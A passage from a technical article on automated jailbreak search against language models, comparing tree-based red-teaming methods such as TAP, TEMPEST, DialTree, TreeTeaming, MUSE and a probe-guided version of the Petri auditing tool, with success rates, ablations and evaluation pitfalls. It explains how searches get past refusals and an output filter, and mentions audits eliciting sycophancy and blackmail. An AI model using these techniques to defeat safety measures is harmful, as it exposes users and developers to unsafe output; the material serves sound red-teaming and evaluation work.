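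A filter on the output did little to stop the search. The researchers put Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, behind each target and replaced unsafe replies with a refusal. TAP still succeeded on 80% of seeds against GPT-4 Turbo and 96% against GPT-4o, according to the GPT-4 judge. The filter did raise the mean number of queries against GPT-4o from 16.2 to 50.0.

Mehrotra and colleagues had developed TAP on the same 50 seeds, which could have inflated its results. To check, they generated 123 new requests after finishing those runs, and TAP still outperformed PAIR.

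### Two programs with the same name

How hard a team searched when it "ran TAP" depends on the implementation and its settings. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, has a TAP attack with defaults of b = 2, w = 3 and d = 5. It starts from several branches instead of one root and can send at most 30 prompts per seed, less than a tenth of TAP's original maximum. The example in its documentation also counts a score of 0.7 out of 1 as a success, while the original requires the top score. The smaller search lowers the success rate, and the looser threshold raises it.

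NVIDIA's testing tool garak keeps the original b, w and d, but by default it cuts the attacker model's history to the last exchange, so a node in round 8 has no more information than one in round 2. It also has only one built-in seed, so a tester who doesn't supply others runs a single campaign.

The tool also includes TAPCached, a static test that sends prompts produced by an earlier TAP search. The documentation marks TAPCached as active by default and the live search as inactive, so a quick scan may not run a tree search. How informative the cached prompts are depends on the target. Of the 42 prompts that worked on GPT-4 Turbo in the original experiment, 34 also worked on GPT-4o but only 6 worked on Claude 3 Opus. A live search against Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 30 of 50 seeds.

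### Ties

Mehrotra and colleagues break ties arbitrarily, which matters because ties are common. Scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so when no reply scores 10, only nine values are possible, and at least five replies in a round of 40 prompts must share a score. Against a well-defended target, nearly all the replies may be flat refusals that score 1, in which case the tie-breaking rule determines the whole frontier.

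If the program breaks ties by keeping the first ten replies in its list, the search can lose the variety that w = 10 was supposed to protect. Suppose all 40 replies score 1. With b = 4, the first ten are children of the first three nodes. If every reply in the next round also scores 1, the first ten are all grandchildren of a single node. Breaking ties at random avoids this bias. The tester should record the random seed (the number that starts the random generator) so that someone else can repeat the same choices.

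### An empty frontier

If the evaluator marks every new prompt as off-topic, nothing is left to send or expand. The risk is greatest in the first round, when there are only b prompts. With the 40% chance assumed earlier, all four go off topic in 13% of campaigns. By the tenth round the frontier has emptied in about 23% of campaigns, nearly always in the early rounds before the tree widens. Prompts from the same history tend to resemble each other, so the true risk may be higher than calculated.

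A campaign that ends this way in round 1 has sent no prompts to the target. If the program records it as a failure, it looks the same as a campaign that sent 340 prompts and got 340 refusals. The tester can have the attacker model try again from the parent nodes or restart from the seed, as long as the tester fixes the rule in advance and reports how often it applied. The log should at least distinguish "frontier empty" from "no success in d rounds".

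### Near-duplicate prompts

The b children of a node all come from the same history, so the attacker model may write nearly the same prompt several times. In PAIR this repetition is worst at the start, because every thread begins with the same empty history. Mehrotra and colleagues found that many of PAIR's first prompts followed almost identical strategies. TAP asks for only four prompts from the empty history, which reduces the repetition but doesn't remove it.

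Duplicate prompts do more harm in a tree than in separate threads. Nearly identical prompts usually get similar replies and scores, so they tend to survive pruning together, and a frontier of ten nodes may then contain only three distinct ideas.

The attacker model's sampling settings affect how much a node's children differ. One of these settings, top-p, limits each choice of word to the most likely candidates that together have a probability of p. Chao and colleagues used 0.9 to encourage variety. The TAP paper lists 0.1, which leaves the model with very few options at each word. If that isn't a misprint, the four children of a node in the original experiment may often have been close copies of each other.

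A program can compare the prompts and delete those that are too similar. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* tried this in its extension of TAP, which runs six searches in parallel, each with a different persona for the attacker. The filter converted each prompt into a numerical representation of its meaning and removed prompts whose similarity exceeded 0.75. It removed 35% of the prompts from the largest of the three attacker models and 43% to 44% from the two smaller ones.

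The filter's effect on the success rate varied by attacker model. With two of them, it cut queries by 32% and 48% and lowered the success rate by only two or three percentage points. With the third, Granite 3.3 8B, it cut queries by 43% but lowered the success rate from 99% to 87%. Small changes in wording evidently mattered for that model, so a tester should try the filter on spare seeds before relying on it.

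### An attacker model that refuses

Most commercial models are trained to avoid writing attacks, even for a tester. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that in preliminary experiments GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write the attacks instead, but it still refused three times in a test of 15 conversations.

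All three refusals happened in conversations with the same target, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program sent nothing to Gemini in those rounds, but they still counted towards the limit of ten per conversation. Owiredu-Ashley points out that Gemini therefore seemed resistant partly because the attacker failed.

A tree search can hide the attacker model's refusals more thoroughly. If the program mistakes a refusal for a prompt, the evaluator will probably delete it as off-topic. If the evaluator lets it through, the target receives an apology, answers politely and scores 1, and the program logs a resisted attack. The program therefore needs to recognise refusals and malformed output before the off-topic check. It can then ask the attacker again, up to a fixed number of tries (five by default in garak).

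Retries won't help if the attacker model always refuses a particular seed. In the GPT-OSS tests, Llama 3.3 70B consistently refused one of the 50 requests, which lowered its success rate by at most two percentage points. With plain TAP, it succeeded on only 58% of seeds, while the much smaller Granite 3.3 8B succeeded on 89%, so that refusal explains little of the gap. A model that is willing to write attacks may still be bad at it, and its size is a poor guide to how well it will do.

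The evaluator can refuse too, since it has to read harmful prompts and replies. A missing score shouldn't default to 1, because the reply the evaluator refused to score may come from a successful attack.

Suppose the attacker model refuses 5 of the company's 50 seeds and the search succeeds on 20 of the others. The success rate is 40% if the 5 count as failures and 44% if the tester leaves them out. Neither figure is satisfactory, because the target was never tested on those 5 seeds, which may well be the most harmful in the set. It is better to rerun the 5 with a different attacker model and report which model attacked which seeds.

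## Choosing what the tree branches over

In TAP, a node is a complete prompt, and after every round the program keeps the w nodes with the highest scores. In other search programs, a node can be a conversation in progress or a general strategy, and the program can use different rules to pick the next node to expand. These choices affect how many attempts the search needs, which weaknesses it can find and what its success rate measures.

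### What a node can be

| A node is | Its child is | The target sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete prompt | A revised prompt | One message in a new conversation | TAP |
| A conversation so far | The same conversation with one more exchange | The whole conversation on that branch | TEMPEST |
| A category of strategies | A specific strategy | Prompts that the program writes to carry out the strategy | TreeTeaming |

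A conversation tree can find weaknesses that appear only after several messages, but it assumes a different threat model. Under the recipe company's specification, every attempt starts a new conversation, so the company would estimate a different probability if it used a conversation tree.

A program that searches over conversations must be able to return to an earlier point and try another message. This is easy with an API where the caller sends the whole conversation each time. A customer using the finished product may have no way to go back, and repeating the same messages may draw different replies. The tree may then overstate what that customer could do with the same number of messages.

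### TEMPEST and its replication

*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) searches over conversations of up to five turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. For every open conversation, the attacker model writes several possible next messages. The program sends them all, and the evaluator scores each reply from 0 to 10, where 10 is a success.

The program ranks conversations by the sum of their scores over all turns. A conversation with scores of 3, 3 and 3 ranks above one with 0, 1 and 7, even though the latest reply in the second is much closer to success. TEMPEST also shares partial successes between branches, whereas TAP keeps each branch's history separate.

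On 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, TEMPEST succeeded on 97% against GPT-4, using an average of 48.2 queries, and on 92% against Llama 3.1 70B, using 51.8. When Zhou and Arel allowed only one branch against GPT-4, the success rate was 41%. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of branching, because a single five-turn conversation uses about a tenth as many queries.

A better comparison is with GOAT, in which an attacker model holds one conversation without branching. With ten fresh starts and 60 queries, GOAT succeeded on 87.9% of requests against GPT-4 and 91.0% against Llama. The tree's success rate was higher by about nine percentage points on GPT-4 and one point on Llama.

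Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran the method on ten newer models in December 2025. The "1,000 harmful behaviors" in the abstract are the same 100 requests run on each of the ten models. The settings were b = 6, w = 12 and d = 5, which allow up to 258 attempts per seed.

| Target | Success rate per seed | Mean queries to the target per seed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.2 |
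| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 33.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 28.0 |

Against Mistral Large 3, 100 successes took 115 queries. Nearly every campaign must have ended with its first message, before the tree could branch. The result is therefore evidence of a weak target and a capable attacker model, but not of the value of tree search.

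Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest success rate, but the search also sent it only about a third as many queries as it sent the GPT-OSS models. Even if every successful campaign took a single query, the 58 failed ones averaged no more than 48. TEMPEST deletes conversations that score zero or close to it, so a run of flat refusals can end a campaign long before it reaches 258 attempts. Young attributes the fall in success rate from 97% to 42% to the model's extended reasoning. That may be largely right, but some of the fall could come from campaigns that ended early.

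In the replication, DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the main evaluator and one of the targets, which affects how to read the results. The reported "average turns" to a jailbreak also reach 22.7 for MiniMax M2, which is impossible in a five-turn conversation. For nine of the ten models, the figure equals the number of stored attacker messages divided by the 100 requests, so it doesn't measure the length of successful conversations.

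Young's replication shows that TEMPEST as a whole still works on many newer models. It does not show how much the branching contributes, because Young did not test the method without its tree.

### DialTree: a tree for training only

Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, use a conversation tree to train an attacker model, then run the trained attacker without the tree. Their method, DialTree, trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a much smaller model. In the main experiment, b = 4, w = 32 and d = 5. In each round, the program deletes malformed and off-topic messages and, if more than 32 nodes remain, keeps 32 at random. Each finished conversation earns a reward of 1 if a classifier judges any reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write messages like those that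 earned rewards.

In the test, the trained attacker held one conversation of up to five turns for each of 200 HarmBench requests. It succeeded on an average of 81.5% of them across 12 targets, and on 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet. Guo and colleagues report query counts for ten of the targets, across which the attacker used a mean of only 2.79 queries. This excludes the many queries to the practice model during training. That training makes sense for a team that will test many targets, but is not worthwhile for a single small test.

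Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker without the tree, using a smaller setup with b = 2. On three targets, the tree raised the average success rate by 9.8 percentage points, to 76.2%. Keeping the tree but removing the format and topic filters, which discard bad branches, lowered the rate by 25 points, leaving it below the rate with the filters and no tree.

The evidence for the 9.8-point gain is encouraging but limited. The attacker trained with the tree did better on nine of ten targets and tied on the other. Those results aren't independent, because each version used one trained attacker for all ten targets. When the researchers repeated the full training five times, the standard deviation on the commercial targets was between 3 and 11 points.

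The success rate rose as the researchers increased the limit on conversation length from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. They suspect that a single reward at the end of a long conversation gives the attacker model too little information about which messages helped.

### TreeTeaming: a tree of strategies

*TreeTeaming* builds a tree of general attack descriptions and generates the individual prompts separately. The root is the overall goal, its children are broad categories, and the leaves are specific strategies. A language model called the orchestrator manages the tree. A second model, the actuator, turns a leaf into pairs of images and text and can try up to five times to refine each pair. A leaf's score is its success rate on 50 randomly chosen requests, which is much more informative than one evaluator's score for one reply.

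The program must repeatedly choose between improving an existing strategy and inventing another. This is the trade-off between *exploitation*, which uses attempts where results are already good, and *exploration*, which uses them where little is known. TreeTeaming settles it with a threshold that falls as the number of strategies, n, grows towards its limit of 15:

```
threshold = the larger of  0.4 × (1 - n/15)  and  0.1
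```

In each round, the program takes one action:

1. It sorts the leaves by success rate.
2. It picks the highest one that is above the threshold and has had fewer than two refinements, and has the orchestrator rewrite it to address its most common cause of failure.
3. If no leaf qualifies, the orchestrator reads the whole tree and adds a new strategy, either in an existing category or in a new one.

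With six strategies, the threshold is 24%. Suppose the best leaf has a 35% success rate but has already had two refinements, and the next best has 20%. Neither qualifies for refinement, so the orchestrator writes a new strategy. By the time there are nine strategies, the threshold has fallen to 16%, so the leaf at 20% qualifies.

Across 12 targets, each tested on 500 requests, success rates ranged from 61.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% against LLaVA-1.5, and the rate against GPT-4o was 87.6%. The limit on attempts was high, since 15 strategies with five tries each allow up to 75 attempts per request.

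The researchers tested the tree by replacing it with a flat list of strategies under the same limits. The success rate fell from 87.6% to 71.8% against GPT-4o, from 92.0% to 87.8% against Gemma 3 27B and from 96.4% to 94.8% against Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The strategies also became less varied. These results support grouping strategies into categories, but they don't test the threshold rule, because both versions used it. Changing the rule's starting value had little effect. Doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the success rate against Gemma by 2.4 points.

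A better actuator mattered more than a better orchestrator. Against the largest Qwen3-VL model, the strongest actuator the researchers tried added 13.4 points, while upgrading the orchestrator added 4.2. A tester with money for one strong model should probably use it as the actuator, which writes the prompts.

Strategies also transfer between targets better than finished prompts. Prompts developed against Qwen2.5-VL succeeded on only 29.4% of requests when sent to GPT-4o. When the actuator wrote new prompts from the same strategies, the rate was 82.8%, close to the 87.6% from a full search. Reusing a tree cut the time for a test from 11.75 hours to 6.82.

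### Which node to expand next

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) treats every search algorithm as a policy for choosing which computations to spend resources on before making a final decision. In a red-team test, queries to the target use the most resources, and the selection rule determines which node gets the next query.

TAP and TEMPEST use **breadth-first search with a width limit**, also called beam search. Jao and Lampinen point out that its compute use is predictable and that its branches can run in parallel. However, the search can't return to a deleted node, even if all the remaining nodes are dead ends.

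**Best-first search** keeps every open node in a queue, whatever its depth, and always expands the one with the highest score. *LLM-First Search* (2025) uses it as a baseline on number puzzles, with a language model estimating how promising each position is. The program can return to a node from round 1 if later ones score lower. But if the evaluator keeps overrating one line of prompts, the program may use the whole budget there.

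**Monte Carlo tree search** records how often it has tried each branch and how well the attempts went. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) describes its four phases for conversations:

1. *Selection:* start at the root and follow the most promising branch at each step, until reaching a message that the program has not tried.
2. *Expansion:* send that message and add the resulting conversation to the tree.
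3. *Simulation:* continue the conversation to its end, without adding every step to the tree.
4. *Update:* use the result to adjust the average of every branch on the path.

The selection phase usually follows the upper-confidence formula. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the version for trees in 2006, building on a 2002 rule by Peter Auer and colleagues, as *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) notes. For each branch i below a node:

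```
value(i) = Q_i / n_i  +  c × sqrt( ln(N) / n_i )

Q_i = total reward from branch i
n_i = visits to branch i
N   = visits to the node above it
c   = a constant that sets how much to explore
```

The first term is the branch's average reward so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the branch gets more visits. The program normally visits every new branch once before applying the formula, then takes the branch with the highest total.

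### A well-tested branch against a little-tested one

Suppose the recipe company allows conversations, and the program has visited a node 50 times. The program converts the evaluator's scores to a scale from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a success). Branch A has had 45 visits, with an average score of 0.20. Branch B has had 5 visits, all refusals.

| | Average | Bonus with c = 0.5 | Total | Total with c = 0.2 |
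|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 45 visits | 0.20 | 0.15 | **0.35** | **0.26** |
| B, 5 visits | 0.00 | 0.44 | **0.44** | **0.18** |

With c = 0.5, the program chooses B because five refusals are weak evidence that the branch is hopeless. If B keeps failing, the program visits it four more times before returning to A. With c = 0.2, the program stays with A. With c = 0, there is no bonus, and *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which applies the method to scientific hypotheses, treats that setting as greedy search.

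No value of c is best for every task. In *LLM-First Search*, 0.5 and 1.0 did about equally well on one puzzle, but 0.5 did better on another. Scores also need to be on the scale c was chosen for. If the program used raw scores from 1 to 10 with c = 0.5, the differences between averages would usually outweigh the bonus.

### Monte Carlo search with a small budget

In a board game, a computer can simulate thousands of continuations with very little compute. Jao and Lampinen note that in a red-team test, simulations use real queries to the target, and the search runs sequentially because each choice depends on earlier results.

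*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies Monte Carlo tree search to conversations. After each exchange, the program also sends the original harmful request to see whether the target will now answer it. Each turn uses two queries, so a full five-turn simulation uses ten. A cap of 100 queries would allow only ten full simulations, too few for meaningful averages. *Odin* (2026), which searches databases of linked facts, rejects Monte Carlo search partly because the method needs hundreds or thousands of simulations per decision.

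Yan and colleagues' attack succeeded on an average of 37.8% of HarmBench requests across five targets, compared with 20.9% for the best earlier conversational method they tested. The rate ranged from 6.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78.5% against Qwen2.5-7B. Their ablation removed types of conversational move and kept the tree, so it did not test whether Monte Carlo selection works better than a simpler rule.

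Their reward is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. This can work if the program continues after a success, as theirs does. But if a campaign stops at the first success, every earlier reward is 0, so all the averages are equal and the formula spreads visits evenly across the branches. A tester who wants to stop early therefore needs graded scores.

The average reward may also be the wrong basis for choosing a branch. One success is enough to end a campaign, so a branch with nine refusals and one near-success may deserve more attempts than a branch with ten mediocre replies. *LLaVAShield* (2025), which searches over conversations with images, uses a selection rule that combines the average reward with the best score found anywhere below the node. The rule also gives a larger exploration bonus to nodes whose own score is high. The disadvantage is that the search keeps returning to a branch because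 of a single mistaken high score.

### Keeping the frontier diverse

A wide frontier only protects against a wrong guess if its nodes differ. Guo and colleagues measured how much wording the conversations in a training tree shared. The overlap fell from 0.554 with b = 1 to 0.221 with b = 2 and 0.160 with b = 4, then rose to 0.269 with b = 8. Past a certain point, the attacker model mostly produced variations of messages it had already written.

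Selection can also reduce diversity by keeping only the descendants of one early prompt. DialTree avoids this bias by choosing survivors at random, but this discards promising nodes. That is less of a problem in training, where failed conversations are useful examples. A program that must find a success within a fixed budget can instead limit how many survivors share a parent. Sharing information between branches, as TEMPEST does, spreads good ideas but may make the branches more alike.

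A simple check is to count how many of the first round's nodes still have descendants in the frontier. If only one does by round 3, a width of ten gives less protection than it seems to.

### Searching without a tree

Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts instead of a tree. In each generation, the program picks some of the better prompts, changes them or combines parts of two, scores the results and replaces weaker members of the population. A new prompt can have two parents, and a high-scoring one can survive for many generations. In TAP, each prompt has one parent and leaves the frontier as soon as the program has expanded it. Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search against published defences.

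This approach suits single prompts better than conversations. A program can combine two prompts into a third, but if it joins the first half of one conversation to the second half of another, the later messages may respond to things the target never said. A population can also fill up with near-copies. The flat list in TreeTeaming's ablation had a similar problem, although it held strategies and did not combine them.

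### Matching the search to the test

The threat model should determine what each node represents. If a real attacker gets only one message, as with an instruction planted in a web page, a conversation tree tests multi-turn attacks that the attacker can't carry out. If the product is a chatbot, a search limited to single prompts may miss weaknesses that users can reach over several turns. A strategy tree makes most sense when there are many seeds or several targets, because estimating a strategy's success rate takes many attempts, which are easier to justify when the team can reuse the strategy.

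The choice of selection rule depends on the evaluator and the budget. Best-first search is a good choice when scores are reliable and queries are scarce. When scores are noisy, a beam is safer because it keeps several candidates, and Monte Carlo search can average out some of the errors given enough visits. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) built a planner that probes each target and then schedules the attacks that look most promising. To guide it, they chose a judge that was right in 88% of the cases it flagged as malicious code. Another judge caught nearly every case but was right in only 63% of those it flagged, and they worried that false alarms would misdirect the planner.

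A large budget makes Monte Carlo or evolutionary search more practical, but beam search is still the simplest choice if the test has to finish quickly. *Odin* prefers beam search for reproducibility because it gives the same result every time. In red-teaming, this holds only if the attacker model, target and evaluator also give repeatable outputs.

The recipe assistant has a cap of K = 100 attempts. A conversation beam with b = 4, w = 6 and d = 5 uses at most 92 of them, and the same cap allows 20 separate five-turn conversations without a tree. Trying both on the ten spare seeds would give the company a first indication of whether branching is worth the extra complexity.

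## Using evaluator scores to prune, and checking that they help

A tree search can beat separate attempts even when its evaluator's scores are worthless, because branching alone produces more varied prompts. Comparing a tree search with separate conversations on the recipe assistant would therefore not show whether the scores help. To find out, a tester has to change only how the program uses the scores.

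### Three uses of feedback

Feedback can affect a search at three points:

1. Before a query, a filter deletes candidates that aren't worth sending, as TAP's off-topic check does.
2. After a query, the program ranks nodes by score and deletes the lowest.
3. Before the next round, the attacker model reads the earlier replies and scores, and writes new prompts in response.

A search program can show scores to the attacker model, filter candidates, or choose survivors by score without doing all three. PAIR shows its scores to the attacker model but prunes nothing. DialTree filters its candidates and then picks survivors at random. An attacker model can also learn from the target's unscored replies, so removing the scores does not remove all the feedback.

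### Scoring a reply or forecasting a branch

TAP's evaluator scores the target's latest reply. But good pruning depends on which nodes will lead to a success later, and the current score may predict this poorly.

Suppose the recipe company's testers search over conversations, again looking for a poem about trains. In one branch, the assistant has written a rhyming soup recipe and then refused twice to go further, and the evaluator gives the branch a 4. In another, the assistant is writing menu cards for a dinner on a sleeper train without refusing. The evaluator gives this branch a 1 because the topic is still cooking, but it may well be closer to a poem about trains than the first branch.

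Jao and Lampinen wrote separate instructions for the judge's two tasks, which are rating how strongly the target's replies so far show the behaviour under test and forecasting the coming turns. A conversation in which the target is gradually giving way can therefore get a high forecast score before anything has gone wrong. The judge must base the forecast on the target's replies, because an attacker's persistence is little evidence of whether the target will yield.

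### The value of a conversation

Jao and Lampinen treat an audit as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a problem in which each choice affects the ones that follow. It has four parts:

- The state is the seed and the conversation so far.
- The action is the attacker model's next message.
- The transition is the target's reply, which is partly random.
- The reward is a judge's score for the behaviour, from 0 to 1.

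The value of a state combines the present reward with the rewards that follow, and gives less weight to distant ones:

```
V(s) = r(s) + γ × (mean or maximum of V over the children of s)

r(s) = the judge's score at this node
γ    = the discount per turn, here 0.9
V(s) = r(s) at the end of a branch
```

The calculation starts at the end of a branch and works backwards. Suppose a conversation with the recipe assistant scores 0, 0.2 and 1.0 over three turns.

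| Node | Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Turn 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Turn 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 + 0.9 × 1.10 | 0.99 |

Turn 1 looks hopeless from its present score, but its value of 0.99 reflects later turns. Values are discounted sums, so they can exceed 1 and are not probabilities.

The mean and maximum can give different values when a node has several children. If turn 1 had a second child with a value of 0.10, the mean of the two would be 0.60 and turn 1 would be worth 0.54, whereas with the maximum it would still be worth 0.99. The two versions performed almost identically on the larger models, although the maximum seems the natural choice for a search that needs only one success. Jao and Lampinen suggest that with only two children per node, the mean and maximum may be too similar to matter.

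The formula can rank a series of middling scores above a single clear success. A conversation that scores 0.4 on all three turns has a value of 1.08 at turn 1, higher than the 0.99 for the conversation that reached a perfect score. A tester who wants one clear success could train on the highest later score instead of the sum.

### Reading the value from inside the target

The program can calculate these values only after a branch has ended, but it has to prune earlier. A Value Probe estimates them from the target's *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Jao and Lampinen build and use a probe in four steps:

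1. They run audits, have a judge score every node, and calculate each node's value.
2. At each node, they record the activations in one layer of the target for every token of the latest exchange, and average them into a list of numbers, h.
3. They fit a list of weights, w, so that the weighted sum w · h comes as close as possible to the calculated value. The target itself does not change.
4. During a new search, the program computes w · h for every candidate and keeps the highest.

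Each behaviour has its own probe. The estimates take almost no extra compute, because the target computes the activations anyway. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it suits developers and testers of open-weight models. The recipe company could use it only if its assistant ran on a model whose activations the company could read.

Step 1 is harder with a robust target, which rarely misbehaves and so provides few high scores to learn from. Jao and Lampinen got around this by reusing conversations with a small model, Gemma 3 4B. They ran the transcripts through a larger model to record its activations and kept the original scores. On Gemma 3 12B and 27B, probes trained on this data guided the search as well as probes trained on the larger models' own conversations, to within about 0.01.

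### Petri and the random tree

The baseline in these experiments was Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it. An auditor model plays the user, simulates any tools, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation when the target resists. A judge model then scores the transcript. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, gives a default limit of 30 turns and describes an optional filter that rejects unrealistic auditor messages. Like TAP, this filter provides feedback before the target is queried, but for a different purpose.

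Petri leaves the choice of branch to the auditor. Jao and Lampinen replaced this with a beam search with b = 2, w = 4 and d = 12, which gives 96 target replies per audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the auditor's messages in every version of the method they compared. They tested 18 behaviours, including sycophancy and blackmail, on three sizes of Gemma 3, and ran ten audits per version for each behaviour and size. To make the comparison fair, they stopped each Petri audit once it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search.

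After each audit, a judge scored every node, and the outcome is the highest of those scores, called the peak score. A mean of 0.80 is the average peak score across audits, not an 80% success rate.

| How the search chose branches | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri's auditor decides | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam, random selection | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam, probe trained on means | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
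| Beam, probe trained on maxima | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam, forecasts by Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Random selection within the tree beat Petri by an average of 0.24 on the smallest model and 0.15 on the other two. Selecting branches with the probes added another 0.06 to 0.10. So roughly 60% to 80% of the probes' lead over Petri came from a search that did not rank its branches.

The smaller gain from ranking is still well supported. Some behaviours are much easier to elicit than others, so the overall means vary a lot and their confidence intervals overlap. Jao and Lampinen therefore compared the arms on each behaviour separately and averaged the differences. For both probes on all three models, the 95% interval for the gain over random selection excluded zero.

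The reason for the random tree's lead over Petri is less clear. It is probably the tree's breadth, which Jao and Lampinen credit. They also credit the beam search's re-scoring of sibling branches every turn, but the random version ignores the scores when it chooses survivors, so re-scoring can't explain its lead. Another possibility is that the two methods had different numbers of replies scored, since the researchers matched tokens, not replies. The peak score is the highest score any reply gets, so every extra reply is another chance of a high score, including a mistaken one. This doesn't affect comparisons between the beam searches, which all had 96 replies.

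Petri is also a general tool, so a search aimed at one behaviour had an advantage over it. Meridian Labs points users who want to measure a single behaviour to a companion program, Bloom.

Claude Opus 4.8, a strong language model, was not clearly better than chance at choosing branches on Gemma 3 27B, the largest target. Its forecasts improved on random selection by 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.07, and took 288 extra model calls per audit, three for each candidate.

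None of the arms ranked nodes the way TAP does, by a judge's score for the current reply. The experiments therefore support ranking by an estimate of future results, but they don't show that this works better than TAP's simpler method.

### An evaluator that looks accurate for the wrong reason

Before settling on Value Probes, Jao and Lampinen trained probes to tell conversations that showed a behaviour from matched ones that didn't. They produced the matched conversations in four ways. Probes trained on two of the four kinds had an AUC of 0.94 on new examples of the same kind (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but averaged only 0.51 and 0.43 on the other kinds. They had apparently learned to recognise the length of the replies, or the style of the model that wrote them, instead of the behaviour.

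Language-model judges can take similar shortcuts. The researchers list several checks, and a tester can apply two of them to almost any evaluator:

- Delete the target's replies and score what remains. The scores should drop to the bottom of the scale.
- Remove the name of the behaviour and the attacker's instructions, then score the transcript again. The scores should barely change.

An evaluator that fails either check is partly scoring the attacker's intentions, so it will favour branches where the attacker asks for something dramatic, regardless of how the target responds.

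### What TAP's ablations tested

An ablation removes one component of a method to see how much it contributes. Mehrotra and colleagues ran two on TAP, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target and the same 50 seeds. They also tried a version whose evaluator could only pass or fail a reply.

| Version | Success rate per seed | Mean queries per seed |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
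| No branching (b = 1), 40 runs per seed | 48% | 33.1 |
| Pass-or-fail scores | 86% | 23.4 |

The off-topic check clearly saves queries. It may also raise the success rate, because off-topic prompts can displace useful ones from the frontier, especially when their scores tie. But the gap of 12 percentage points is a difference of only six seeds and could be partly luck.

The drop from 84% to 48% is too large to attribute to chance, but it does not isolate the effect of branching. A single chain uses few queries, so the researchers repeated it 40 times and counted a seed as a success if any repetition worked. The mean was 33.1 queries per seed, so the 26 seeds that failed can have averaged no more than about 63 queries each. That is fewer than two per repetition, so most chains must have ended almost immediately.

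The off-topic check probably explains this. When it removes a prompt from a tree, there are usually siblings that can still be expanded, but removing a prompt from a chain leaves nothing to expand. The version without branching therefore mostly tested very short chains. A fairer version would have the attacker model generate a replacement prompt and continue the chain.

Neither ablation removed the ranking by score. The pass-or-fail version comes closest, because all failed replies tie and the program has no basis for choosing between them, and it did as well as full TAP. This suggests that ranking contributed little against GPT-4 Turbo, but the test was weak, and a harder target would make a better one. TAP keeps ten nodes, so it deletes nothing by rank until a round produces more than ten. With b = 4, that can't happen before the second round, after as many as 20 queries. The mean was 22.5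 queries, so many campaigns must have succeeded before the ranking had any effect.

### Gains that come from more attempts

A search may also succeed simply because it makes many attempts. The simplest check is to send the unmodified seed repeatedly and count it as a success if any reply qualifies. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B Chat, using 50 samples per seed at a high temperature of 2.0, and found a success rate of 0.83. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 0.88 on the same 160 prompts, also with about 50 attempts.

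The two figures come from different judges, so the gap of 0.05 is only approximate. Since many of those 160 prompts were harmless, 0.83 is a poor measure of how unsafe Llama 2 was. Still, most of the other methods scored below 0.6 on this model. If an attack scores no higher than plain repetition, its score is not evidence that its attacker model or its tree adds anything.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a starker mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks. The attack that varies the target's sampling settings had a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for GCG. But it could select the best of 392 replies to each request, while GCG had one. Even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

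Repeating the seed is a limited baseline. It achieves little if the target runs at temperature 0, and very high temperatures can produce garbled text that an automatic judge may misread. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend adding a stronger baseline, Best-of-N, which randomly changes the prompt before each attempt. Best-of-N works at any temperature and, like repetition, uses no feedback from the target.

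A result in *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a comparison needs equal budgets. The paper's main target, Jev, is a decision model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. The search edits the input, checks how far Jev's probabilities have moved towards a wrong answer, and uses that to write better edits. On a sample of 465 attacks, a single proposal turned a correct decision into a wrong one in 13.1% of cases, while the full search did so in 43.2%.

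Hu and colleagues say that the gain of 30 points combines the effects of the larger budget, the choice among candidates and the feedback. The full search had limits of 64 to 1,024 queries per attack, depending on the method, while the single proposal had one. Attacks that ended within 24 queries had already reached 29.0%, about half of the gain, which suggests how much the budget matters. In most of their methods, those 24 queries are the first batch of proposals, which the generator writes before it receives any results.

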